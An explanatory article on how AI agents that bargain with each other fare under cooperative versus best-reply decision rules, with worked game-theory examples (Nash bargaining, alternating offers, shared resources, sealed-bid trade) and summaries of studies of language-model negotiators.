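# Cooperative and best-reply bargaining strategies for AI agents that negotiate with other agents

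## What are the cooperative rule and the best-reply rule?

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from a deal decide which deal to make. Companies can now use AI agents, programs that negotiate prices, delivery dates or shares of a common resource for someone. When both sides use AI agents, the result depends on the decision rules the agents follow. Designers can choose between two broad kinds of rule, cooperative and best-reply.

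For example, two agents might be negotiating the price of a machine part, one buying for a manufacturer and one selling for a supplier. The part costs the supplier 200 to make and is worth 300 to the manufacturer, so a deal creates a surplus of 100 for them to share. The buying agent also has an offer of 280 from a rival supplier, which would give it a gain of 20. The selling agent has no other customer.

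The buying agent could choose whatever action gains it the most, given what it expects the supplier to do. If it expects the supplier to accept anything above 205, it offers a little over 205. If it expects the supplier to refuse anything below 270, it pays 270, since a gain of 30 still beats the 20 it can get elsewhere. If it expects the supplier to refuse anything below 290, it walks away.

The agent could instead start by asking which deal is best for both parties and what its own part in that deal is. To answer, it needs a standard of joint benefit. Under one widely used standard, the best price is 240, so the agent proposes 240 and accepts it if the other agent proposes it.

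Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, draw the same contrast for human players. In their account of standard game theory, each player starts by asking "What do I want?" and then works out what to do, given what the others will probably do. A player who reasons as a member of a team starts by asking "What do we want?", looks for the outcome that is best for the group and, if there is exactly one, does their part to bring it about.

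### Best replies, equilibria and efficient outcomes

A *payoff* is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. In the price example, it is the money gained. A *strategy* is a full plan of what a player will do in each possible situation. u₁(s₁, s₂) is player 1's payoff when player 1 follows strategy s₁ and player 2 follows s₂, and u₂(s₁, s₂) is player 2's payoff.

Strategy s₁ is a *best reply* to s₂ if u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(t, s₂) for every other strategy t that player 1 could use. Player 1 rarely knows s₂ for certain, so it relies on a belief, which is a probability for each thing the counterpart might do. A *best-reply agent* always picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff under its belief. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes a simple way to form this belief, called fictitious play. The agent assumes that its counterpart's strategy is fixed,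 counts how often the counterpart has taken each action so far, and plays a best reply to those frequencies.

A pair of strategies (a₁, a₂) is a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best reply to the other:

u₁(a₁, a₂) ≥ u₁(t₁, a₂) for every t₁, and u₂(a₁, a₂) ≥ u₂(a₁, t₂) for every t₂.

In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose two agents each name a price at the same moment and trade only if the prices match. Every matching pair from 200 to 280 is then an equilibrium, so the agents could both name 210 or both name 270. Best-reply reasoning rules out a sale at 300, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining prices the agents will reach.

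An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no other feasible outcome makes one party better off without making the other worse off. In symbols, an outcome with payoffs (u₁, u₂) is efficient if no feasible (v₁, v₂) has v₁ ≥ u₁ and v₂ ≥ u₂ with at least one inequality strict. Every sale at a price between 200 and 280 is efficient, because changing the price only moves money from one side to the other. Failing to trade is inefficient.

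A game's equilibria can differ from its efficient outcomes. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Baumann's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the best reply to either choice, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

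The price negotiation is a different kind of game, called a *bargaining problem*. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a game with several Pareto-efficient equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. Both agents want to reach one of these equilibria, but they disagree about which.

Such games can have many equilibria. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (January 2026) uses a game called the Bargaining Table, in which two players each assign every disk on a board to themselves or the other player, without seeing the other's choices. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player collects its value. If they disagree, each incurs a penalty of 20% of that value. Every way of dividing the disks without a dispute is an equilibrium, so a game with k disks has 2ᵏ equilibria, or 1,024 for ten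 disks.

The *disagreement point* d = (d₁, d₂) is the pair of payoffs that the parties get if they reach no deal. For the buyer and the supplier, it is (20, 0).

### Choosing one efficient deal

A *cooperative agent*, as the term is used from here on, selects a Pareto-efficient outcome by some standard of joint benefit and plays its part in it. The standard takes the form of a *welfare function*, a formula that ranks outcomes by the payoffs of all parties. The best known comes from the mathematician John Nash. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible outcome, at least as good for each party as no deal, that maximises

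(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

In the price example, let x be the buyer's share of the surplus of 100, which leaves 100 − x for the supplier. The product to maximise is (x − 20)(100 − x), or −x² + 120x − 2000. Its slope, 120 − 2x, is zero at x = 60, so the buyer gets 60 and the supplier gets 40, at a price of 240. The product there is 40 × 40 = 1,600, compared with 30 × 50 = 1,500 for an even split.

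The buyer ends up with more because it had an alternative if the talks failed. Measured from the disagreement point, each side gains 40. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) noted the general result that when both sides can measure their gains in money and transfer it freely, each makes the same money profit.

Nash derived the product formula from conditions that a solution should meet when two highly rational bargainers have equal skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. No other feasible outcome may be better for both. If the situation is symmetric, the gains must be equal. If the parties would settle on an outcome from a set of options, they should still settle on it when some of the other options are removed. And since a scale of preference has no natural unit, multiplying one party's payoffs by a positive constant must not change the deal.

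Only the product rule satisfies all of these. To prove this, we can set the disagreement point to zero and rescale the payoffs so that the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because a lottery between that outcome and (1, 1) would reach a product above 1. All the options therefore lie in a symmetric region on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that region, efficiency and symmetry require the solution to be (1, 1). Cutting the region back to the real options removes only outcomes that the parties had not chosen, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

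Both sides gain equally in the money example, but the rule doesn't require equal gains. Nash also worked through a case in which two people, Bill and Jack, swap belongings without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, according to Nash's table of values. Each man's units measure only his own preferences, so Bill's larger number doesn't mean he got the better deal.

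Other welfare functions rank the same outcomes differently. *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) describes rules that pick the feasible efficient outcome with the highest sum, product or minimum of the parties' payoffs. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) used four axioms to derive a standard that compares each party's gain with the most that party could have hoped for.

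| Standard | Outcome it selects | Buyer's and supplier's shares of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains over the disagreement point | 60 and 40 |
| Utilitarian | Largest sum of payoffs | Any split, since every sale sums to 100 |
| Egalitarian | Efficient outcome with the largest gain for whichever party gains less | 60 and 40 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Efficient outcome at which both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain | 60 and 40 |

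The standards lead to the same deal in the last column because the example is simple, with money passing from one side to the other without loss. In other games they can lead to different deals, and two cooperative agents with different standards may then fail to agree.

The standards also require different information. Doubling all of one party's payoffs changes the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions but not the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, so an agent that uses either of the first two must be able to compare a unit of its own payoff with a unit of the other side's. Baumann adds that maximising the sum of payoffs can leave one party worse off than with no deal, which is why theorists do not usually count it as a bargaining solution. All four standards require the agent to know what the counterpart values. Stastny and colleagues assumed this in their experiments but concede that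 it may be unrealistic, since parties have reasons to hide their preferences.

### Exploitation, unequal deals and failed deals

Critics of cooperative agents worry mostly about exploitation, a word that writers use loosely. *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) describes exploitation as profiting at another player's expense, which leaves open how much the other player should have earned. Baumann points out that one agent may see an outcome as fair while another sees it as exploitation, even when both can see every payoff.

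*Exploitation* here means that a cooperative or accommodating agent earns less than it would at the game's reference equilibrium, because its counterpart takes advantage of its rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each agent gets 1 at the only equilibrium. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 against a defector, so it loses 1 to exploitation.

When a game has several equilibria, the analyst has to say which one payoffs are measured against. In Baumann's version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. This last outcome is an equilibrium, and the cooperator's 1 is no loss relative to it. But the game also has an equilibrium in which each player cooperates or defects with equal probability and expects a payoff of 2, so relative to that equilibrium the cooperator loses 1.

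The price negotiation needs the same care. Suppose the buying agent applies the Nash formula to whatever outside option the supplier reports, and the supplier falsely claims that selling to another customer would give it a gain of 60. If x is the amount paid above the original price of 240, the buying agent now maximises (x − 20)(40 − x), which gives x = 30 and a price of 270. It loses 30 because its rule relied on a number that the supplier could make up.

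An unequal split doesn't by itself mean that one side took advantage of the other. With honest reports, the supplier gets 40 and the buyer gets 60 because the buyer had the better alternative. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* (2022) gives a starker example, in which a gangster and his sidekick walk up to a restaurant table and the gangster takes the best seat. Both can predict that open bargaining would have ended the same way, because the gangster holds nearly all the power. Some may call this outcome unfair, but it is still the deal that the cooperative rule would produce from that starting point.

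If the buyer insists on 230 and the supplier on 250, they fail to agree. The buyer then goes to the rival and gains 20, while the supplier gets nothing. Both do worse than they would have at 240, and neither profits from the other's loss.

### Goal, rule, trained policy and tone

People call an agent "cooperative" for at least four reasons, and an experiment on one of them may say little about the others.

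Some people use "cooperative" to describe the agent's goal. In Baumann's model, agent 1 maximises its own payoff plus α times agent 2's payoff, where α runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that cares equally about both. Gold and Colman use a game called Hi-Lo to show that a high α need not turn a best-reply agent into a cooperative one. Two players each choose High or Low. If both choose High they get 2 each, if both choose Low they get 1 each, and if they differ they get nothing. High is the best reply only for a player who expects the other to choose High, so best-reply reasoning alone doesn't settle what either should choose. Making both players altruists doesn't help, because their payoffs are equal in every outcome and caring about the other's payoff leaves the best replies unchanged. A player who follows the cooperative rule chooses High because the pair does best when both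 choose it, which works as long as both players know that both reason this way.

The cooperative rule does not require a generous goal. Misyak and Chater propose, without assuming altruism, that people choose what they would agree to do if they could bargain openly, and score the possible agreements by Nash's product. They illustrate this with the Boobytrap game, a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third option. Each player gets 30 if both cooperate and 20 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 40. Either player may instead choose a boobytrap, which works like cooperation but lowers that player's payoff by 1 and leaves a defecting opponent with −100.

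The only equilibrium is still mutual defection, because a player who expects no defection would rather save the cost of the trap. But two selfish players who could talk would agree to both buy the trap, since each would then get 29 instead of 20. Neither could cheat on that agreement at the other's expense. They can do even better if each buys the trap with a probability just above 1/14, which is enough to make defection unprofitable. Misyak and Chater report that people's choices in the game fitted this account better than the equilibrium prediction. In *How could we make a social robot?*, Chater (2023) recommends the same kind of reasoning for AI systems but acknowledges that it needs a deeper theory of bargaining than game theory now offers.

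Selfish agents can also end up cooperating when each plays its best reply. A buying agent that expects to order from the same supplier every month may find that a moderate price is its best reply, because the supplier can retaliate for a harsh one the next month. Selfish play can even lead to the Nash bargaining solution, which *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation in which each player acts for itself.

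For agents that learn, "cooperative" often describes the trained policy, meaning the behaviour that results from training. Baumann discusses Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a training method in which each learner accounts for how its actions will change what the other learns next. LOLA learners try to shape their opponents to their own advantage, yet they end up cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA agents, which have no explicit welfare function, alongside agents they had trained on a welfare function they chose. Two agents from such a study can behave alike in one game even though they were trained to pursue very different objectives.

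The same caution applies to language models, because observers usually have to infer a model's rule from its behaviour. In the Bargaining Table experiments, *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* paired OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B with recorded choices of human players and found that it performed comparably to a "cooperative player". The comparison is based on payoffs and missed equilibria, so it is good evidence of how the model played those games but weak evidence of why it played that way.

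Finally, "cooperative" can describe an agent's tone. A buying agent with a cooperative tone can thank the supplier warmly, sympathise with its costs and still refuse to pay more than 205, while one with a cooperative rule can offer 240 in a single curt line. Instructing a language model to be friendly certainly changes its tone, but an experimenter has to check its offers to find out whether its rule changed too.

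## What does each rule lead to in simple bargaining and resource games?

An agent can lose nothing or a large part of its payoff by choosing one rule over the other, depending on the game. In the first two games below, best-reply agents can obtain all the available gains, although they may struggle to agree on a deal. In the last two, they miss some of the gains, and when a cooperative agent meets a best-reply agent, the cooperative agent earns less.

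### Dividing 100 with simultaneous demands

In the *Nash demand game*, two agents divide 100. Each demands an amount without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded; otherwise, both get nothing.

An agent that expects its counterpart to demand 40 should demand 60, because a lower demand would get it less and a higher one would lose the deal. The best reply to any demand y below 100 is 100 − y. Two demands that add to 100 are therefore best replies to each other, whether the split is 50/50 or 99/1, and all of these splits are efficient. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, note that the game also has equilibria that end in disagreement. If both agents demand 100, for example, each gets nothing and neither can do better by changing only its own demand.

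So best-reply reasoning allows several efficient deals but doesn't pick one, and the agents can miss them all. Suppose each agent expects the other to demand 40. Both demand 60 and get nothing. If they then learn by fictitious play, each chooses its best reply to the frequencies of the other's past demands. Demanding 40 gets 40 whether the other demands 40 or 60. Demanding 60 earns something only when the other demands 40, so it is better once the other has demanded 40 more than two thirds of the time. Both agents see the same history, so they keep switching together. In the long run, they both demand 40 in two thirds of rounds and both demand 60 in the rest. Each averages about 27 per round, compared with 50 from an equal split.

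Two cooperative agents that use the Nash bargaining solution each demand 50 and get it. A best-reply agent that knows it is facing one of them also demands 50, because that is the best reply to 50. In this game, a cooperative agent with a known, efficient demand loses nothing to a best-reply agent.

Nash found that slight uncertainty about the size of the total can also determine how agents split it. Let P(S) be the probability that demands adding up to S are feasible. An agent that demands g₁ while the other demands g₂ expects g₁ × P(g₁ + g₂). If it asks for slightly more, it gains in proportion to P and loses in proportion to g₁ times the rate at which P falls. At a best reply the gain equals the loss, so g₁ is P divided by that rate. The same formula gives g₂, so the demands must be equal. As the uncertainty shrinks, any equilibrium in which the agents have some chance of a deal approaches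 50/50. Best-reply agents then reach the Nash bargaining solution without either aiming for it, provided both have the same P.

### Taking turns to make offers

Most negotiators can respond to an offer they don't like with a counteroffer. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model of *alternating offers*, one agent proposes how to divide a surplus of 1, and the other accepts or refuses. An agent that refuses makes its own proposal one period later, and the two keep taking turns, with no fixed end, until one accepts. Each agent values a share received one period later at only d times its size, where the *discount factor* d is between 0 and 1. A more patient agent has a higher d.

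Suppose that whoever is proposing can expect to keep x. An agent that refuses an offer becomes the proposer one period later, so refusing is worth dx to it now. The current proposer should therefore offer exactly dx and keep the rest:

x = 1 − dx, which gives x = 1/(1 + d).

With d = 0.9, the first proposer keeps 0.526 and the other agent gets 0.474. They agree at once, so none of the surplus is lost to delay.

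This solution requires a stricter kind of equilibrium than the demand game did. If its counterpart would believe any threat, an agent could threaten to refuse every offer below 0.8, and the counterpart would be making a best reply by giving in. Rubinstein required a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each agent's plan is a best reply from every point in the negotiation, including points that the agents never reach. This rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out.

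A short argument, adapted from Binmore and colleagues' proof, shows that no other such equilibrium exists. Let M be the most and m the least that the first proposer can get in any such equilibrium. The responder can get at most dM by refusing, so it accepts any offer above dM. The proposer can therefore secure 1 − dM, so m ≥ 1 − dM. The responder can also get at least dm by refusing, so M ≤ 1 − dm. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives M − m ≤ d(M − m). Since d is below 1, M and m must be equal.

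In this model, a more patient agent gets a larger share. If the first proposer's discount factor is d₁ and the other agent's is d₂, the first proposer gets a share of (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). A proposer with a factor of 0.9 facing an agent with 0.8 gets 0.71, but only 0.36 if the factors are swapped. When both agents have the same factor, the advantage of going first disappears as that factor approaches 1, and each gets half.

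*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects this result to the cooperative standard. In one of its models, agents settle because they dislike delay, and in the other, because the talks might break down. In both, the equilibrium approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. Two best-reply agents can therefore reach nearly the same deal as two cooperative agents that use Nash's formula.

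The designer still has to choose the right disagreement point for the formula. In the machine-part example, the Nash bargaining solution gave a price of 240 because the buyer could gain 20 from a rival supplier. Alternating offers lead to that price if the agents settle to avoid the risk of a breakdown, and a breakdown would send the buyer to the rival. The price ends up close to 250 if the agents settle only to avoid delay, and the buyer can go to the rival whenever it has refused an offer. With d = 0.9, the buyer can then expect at least 47 of the surplus of 100 by continuing to bargain, so it has no reason to leave for 20. The rival's offer affects the price only when it is worth more than the buyer would get by staying.

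Efficient play also depends on details of the rules. If each agent instead pays the same small fixed cost per period, then in some equilibria the agents refuse offers and delay agreement, losing part of the surplus even though each knows everything about the other. If the agents can divide a dollar only into whole cents and d is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. The second case could easily arise between software agents, which often quote prices in round units and lose almost nothing by waiting one more message.

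*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) compared bargaining between language-model agents with Rubinstein's prediction. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now an old model, as both buyer and seller, and told each side the other's limit. When they varied the seller's cost, the seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence of best-reply reasoning, because a seller that always aimed for the same fraction would produce the same pattern. Two other results fit the theory more closely. The seller, which always moved first, had an advantage, and agents prompted to be busy and impatient settled for worse prices. However, the researchers did not give the agents a discount factor but estimated it from the prices afterwards, so they could not test whether the agents reached the exact split the formula requires.

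### Taking from a shared resource

Best-reply agents do worse when each one's choice imposes a cost on the other. Suppose two agents draw on a common resource, such as a fishing ground or a shared computing cluster, and each unit becomes less valuable the more they take in total. If agent 1 takes x and agent 2 takes y, each unit is worth 12 − x − y, so agent 1 earns

x(12 − x − y).

Both agents choose at the same moment and play once.

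For a given y, agent 1's payoff is greatest where its slope, 12 − 2x − y, is zero, so its best reply is x = (12 − y)/2. Two best-reply agents are in equilibrium when x = y = (12 − x)/2, which gives x = 4. They take 8 units in total, each unit is worth 4, and each agent earns 4 × 4 = 16.

Cooperative agents choose how much to take together. If they take T units in total, they jointly earn T(12 − T), which is greatest at T = 6. They split this equally, so each takes 3 units. Each unit is worth 12 − 6 = 6, so each agent earns 3 × 6 = 18.

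If a best-reply agent expects its cooperative counterpart to take 3, it takes (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5. Together they take 7.5, so each unit is worth 12 − 7.5 = 4.5. The best-reply agent earns 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, and the cooperative agent earns 3 × 4.5 = 13.5.

| Pair of agents | Amounts taken | Payoffs | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two best-reply agents | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| Two cooperative agents | 3 and 3 | 18 and 18 | 36 |
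| One best-reply, one cooperative | 4.5 and 3 | 20.25 and 13.5 | 33.75 |

The cooperative agent in the last row earns 2.5 less than the 16 it would get at the equilibrium, so it is exploited in the sense defined earlier. Its restraint still raises the joint payoff above the 32 that two best-reply agents earn, but the best-reply agent gets all of that increase plus the 2.5 that the cooperative agent loses.

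When both agents are taking 3, a tiny increase by one of them raises its own payoff by 3 per extra unit and lowers the other agent's payoff by the same amount. The joint payoff doesn't change, so a cooperative agent has no reason to take more. A best-reply agent counts only its own gain, so it keeps taking more until a further unit would gain it nothing, even though that unit would still harm the other agent.

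The incentives are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each agent can take only 3 or 4. If both take 3, they earn 18 each, and if both take 4, they earn 16 each. If one takes 4 and the other takes 3, the first earns 20 and the second earns 15. With many users, this kind of conflict becomes what Baumann and others call the *tragedy of the commons*, in which self-interested users deplete or spoil a shared resource.

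This game has only one round, so a cooperative agent cannot retaliate as it could in repeated play. Neither agent can commit to an amount before the other chooses.

### Trading when each side's value is private

In the first three games, each agent knew what the other stood to gain. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a game without that knowledge. A seller has an item that costs it c to give up, and a buyer values the item at v. Each knows only its own number. The buyer submits a sealed bid and the seller a sealed ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade halfway between the two.

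Suppose v and c are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A deal is worth making whenever v is above c. The cooperative rule here is to be honest, so the buyer bids v and the seller asks c. Two honest agents make every worthwhile deal and share each gain equally. A worthwhile deal is possible half the time and has an average gain of 1/3, so the expected surplus is 1/6. Each agent gets half of that on average, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

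A best-reply buyer that knows the seller is honest can do better by bidding below its value. If it bids b, it trades whenever c is below b, which happens with probability b. The seller's average ask in those cases is b/2, so the average price is halfway between b and b/2, or 3b/4. The buyer's expected gain is

b(v − 3b/4),

which is greatest when v − 3b/2 = 0. The buyer therefore bids two thirds of its value, 2v/3. It expects to gain (2v/3)(v − v/2) = v²/3, which averages 1/9 over all values of v.

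The honest seller trades less often and at a lower price. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.9 now bids 0.6 and loses every deal with a seller whose cost is between 0.6 and 0.9. The seller's expected gain from a bid b is b²/4. With b = 2v/3 this equals v²/9, which averages 1/27 over the buyer's possible values. Shading raises the buyer's expected gain by 1/36 and lowers the seller's by 5/108, so the joint surplus falls by 1/54.

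If both sides play best replies, one equilibrium has the buyer bid 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller ask 2c/3 + 1/4. In this equilibrium, asks are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. A bid b in that range wins with probability (3/2)(b − 1/4), at an average price of 3b/4 + 1/16, so the buyer's expected gain is greatest at b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller's side works the same way.

The agents now trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A positive difference t = v − c has density 1 − t, so the expected surplus is the integral of t(1 − t) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. Each agent gets half of this on average, 9/128 or about 0.070. Together they realise 84% of the possible surplus of 1/6 and lose the rest by missing deals with gains of less than 1/4.

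| Buyer and seller | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1/12 (0.083) | 1/12 (0.083) | 100% |
| Best-reply buyer, honest seller | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/27 (0.037) | 89% |
| Both in the linear equilibrium | 9/128 (0.070) | 9/128 (0.070) | 84% |

This equilibrium is called *linear* because each offer is a straight-line function of the agent's own value or cost. There are many other equilibria. In one, the buyer always bids 0, the seller always asks 1, and they never trade. In another, the agents trade only when the buyer's value is above 0.5 and the seller's cost is below 0.5, always at a price of 0.5, and they get 75% of the possible surplus. *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Leininger, Linhart and Radner, 1987) found a very large set of equilibria, ranging from worthless ones to the best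 that strategic traders can achieve. It concluded that equilibrium theory gives no basis for recommending the procedure in practice.

People seem to do better than that conclusion suggests. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which participants captured a large portion of the gains from trade and behaved roughly as the linear equilibrium predicts. Software agents that learned separately might settle on different equilibria, so they may not do as well.

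### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Better bargaining rules cannot recover all of the missing 16%. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can make two strategic traders complete every worthwhile deal under the following conditions:

- Each trader knows its own value for the item, and the two values are independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
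- Both traders are risk-neutral, and the value of the item to them doesn't depend on how much money they have.
- Each trader takes part only if it expects no loss, given its own value.
- No outsider adds money.

The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and any other procedure because of the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both traders for their values and then carry out what they would have done in that equilibrium. Neither trader could gain by lying to the mediator, because it would then also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium. So if no procedure based on honest reports can be efficient under these conditions, no other procedure can be either.

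The uniform example shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose a procedure completes every worthwhile deal and makes honesty a best reply. A buyer with value v then trades with probability v, since that is the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + e, could pretend that its value was v and gain e more per trade than the buyer with value v. Honesty is therefore its best reply only if it expects at least ev more than that buyer. Adding up these steps from zero shows that a buyer with value v must expect at least v²/2, which averages 1/6. By the same reasoning, the seller must also expect at least 1/6 on average. Together they require at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply at least another 1/6.

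Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that in the uniform case no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised procedure yields more expected surplus than the linear equilibrium. So 84% is the most that best-reply agents can achieve on average under these conditions.

The theorem also limits what a cooperative rule can achieve. A cooperative agent usually has to rely on the other side to report its own value. If the agent trusts that report, a best-reply counterpart will misreport, like the buyer that bids two thirds of its value. If designers change the rule to make honesty the counterpart's best reply, the rule must miss some worthwhile deals, require a subsidy or leave some traders expecting a loss.

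The theorem assumes that each trader does whatever earns it the most, so this limit doesn't apply to two agents that stay honest even when they could gain by lying. They earn 1/12 each instead of 9/128. But each has to rely on the other's honesty, since either could gain by shading.

The theorem fails when values can take only a few separate levels. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with equal probability. A fixed price of 2, with trade only if both accept, completes every worthwhile deal. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that a trader's wealth doesn't affect how much it will pay, and found that efficient trade is possible if preferences don't respond too strongly to private information. Assuming less sophisticated traders helps less. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms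 for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, considered traders that think only a few steps ahead about each other, and showed that the impossibility result still holds if the procedure must make honesty their best strategy.

### Mixing honest and strategic traders

*(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) shows why adding a few honest agents to a market of best-reply agents could reduce the total gains, even though honest traders never miss a worthwhile deal with each other. An honest seller's low ask makes a low bid less risky for the buyer and more profitable when it succeeds, so strategic buyers have reason to bid further below what the item is worth to them.

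In the main example, the seller's cost is 10 or 70 and the buyer's value is 30 or 90. If everyone is strategic, one equilibrium has no missed deals. The low-cost seller and the low-value buyer both name 30, and the high-cost seller and the high-value buyer both name 70. The low-value buyer gains nothing by paying 30, but it has no better option. Once some sellers honestly ask 10, that buyer does better by bidding less than 30 and buying only from them. It then misses its deals with strategic sellers, who ask 30, so any positive share of honest traders eliminates the efficient equilibrium.

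Possajennikov and Saran tested this by sometimes matching human participants with a computer that bid honestly. Efficiency did not fall. It rose in some settings, but only because the computers traded honestly. Participants did not shade their bids noticeably more when they might be facing a computer. They had also failed to coordinate on the efficient equilibrium when no computers were present, so there was less efficiency to lose. Software that calculates best replies accurately might respond more sharply to honest traders than these participants did.

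A more recent experiment included agents that came close to doing that calculation. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips with private values. The Bayesian agents updated a belief about the other players' values after every response and proposed the trade with the highest expected payoff for themselves. The other players often refused these proposals, but groups of Bayesian agents still achieved 74–80% of the largest possible joint surplus. In the version with three types of chip, people reached 59% and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 62%.

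The Bayesian agents knew the exact distribution of values and could search the possible trades systematically, so their lead may come from better calculation as much as from their rule. They also played only against copies of themselves. The experiment shows that self-interested proposals can lead to a high joint surplus under private information, but it included no agents that followed an explicit cooperative rule.

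## When is a cooperative agent exploited, and how can it protect itself?

In one round of the shared-resource game, a cooperative agent that met a best-reply agent earned 13.5 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 16. If the two play repeatedly and the cooperative agent always takes 3 units, it earns 2.5 less than the equilibrium payoff each round, or 25 less over ten rounds.

An agent like this is an *unconditional cooperator*. A *conditional cooperator* also begins by taking 3 but stops when the counterpart takes more than its share. If the conditional cooperator takes 4 in every later round, the counterpart's best reply is also 4, and both earn 16. The conditional cooperator loses 2.5 in the first round and nothing after that.

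### How retaliation makes cooperation pay

Suppose two agents play the resource game repeatedly with no fixed end. One follows a rule called *grim trigger*, which means it takes 3 as long as both agents have always taken 3, and otherwise takes 4 forever. As in the alternating-offers model, a payoff one round later is worth d times as much as a payoff now. The factor d can also include the chance that there is another round.

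A counterpart that always takes 3 earns 18 per round, which is worth 18/(1 − d) in total. One that deviates earns 20.25 once and 16 in every later round, which is worth 20.25 + 16d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if

18 ≥ 20.25(1 − d) + 16d, which gives d ≥ 2.25/4.25 = 9/17, or about 0.53.

With a discount factor of d = 0.9, cooperating is worth 180 and deviating is worth 164.25, so a best-reply agent that looks ahead will take 3 even if it doesn't care about the other agent's payoff. The threat to take 4 after a deviation is believable because both agents taking 4 is the one-round equilibrium.

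Permanent punishment is harsher than it needs to be. Each round of punishment lowers the deviator's payoff by 2, so one round doesn't cancel the gain of 2.25, but two rounds do if d is at least about 0.67. The shorter punishment deters only more patient counterparts, but it lets the pair return to cooperation.

Language-model agents don't seem to consider how long an interaction is likely to last when they decide whether to cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests them in games where each player is tempted to free-ride, found that their cooperation in repeated play was insensitive to the probability of another round. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four recent models from three companies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. An agent that cooperates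 by default may keep cooperating even when the interaction is too short for retaliation to protect it.

### Meeting an unknown counterpart

Usually an agent doesn't know which kind of counterpart it will meet. Suppose a share p of a large population are conditional cooperators and the rest are best-reply agents that consider only the current round. Agents meet in random pairs and play T rounds, without discounting. The best-reply agents can tell whom they face, so they earn 4.5 against a conditional cooperator in the first round and 4 in every other case. We also assume that conditional cooperators don't cheat each other in the last round, although they would be tempted to if they knew it was the last, since nobody can retaliate afterwards.

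A conditional cooperator earns 18T with its own kind and 16T − 2.5 with a best-reply agent. A best-reply agent earns 16T + 4.25 with a conditional cooperator and 16T with its own kind. Their average payoffs are

- 16T + 2Tp − 2.5(1 − p) for conditional cooperators, and
- 16T + 4.25p for best-reply agents.

The conditional cooperators do better if p is greater than 2.5/(2T − 1.75).

| Rounds with each counterpart | Share of conditional cooperators above which they do better |
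|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Never |
| 3 | 59% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 100 | 1.3% |

These thresholds are somewhat pessimistic, because a real best-reply agent may not recognise a cooperator immediately. If the agent took 4 in the first round against everyone, a conditional cooperator would lose only 1 to it, and the threshold at ten rounds would fall to about 6%.

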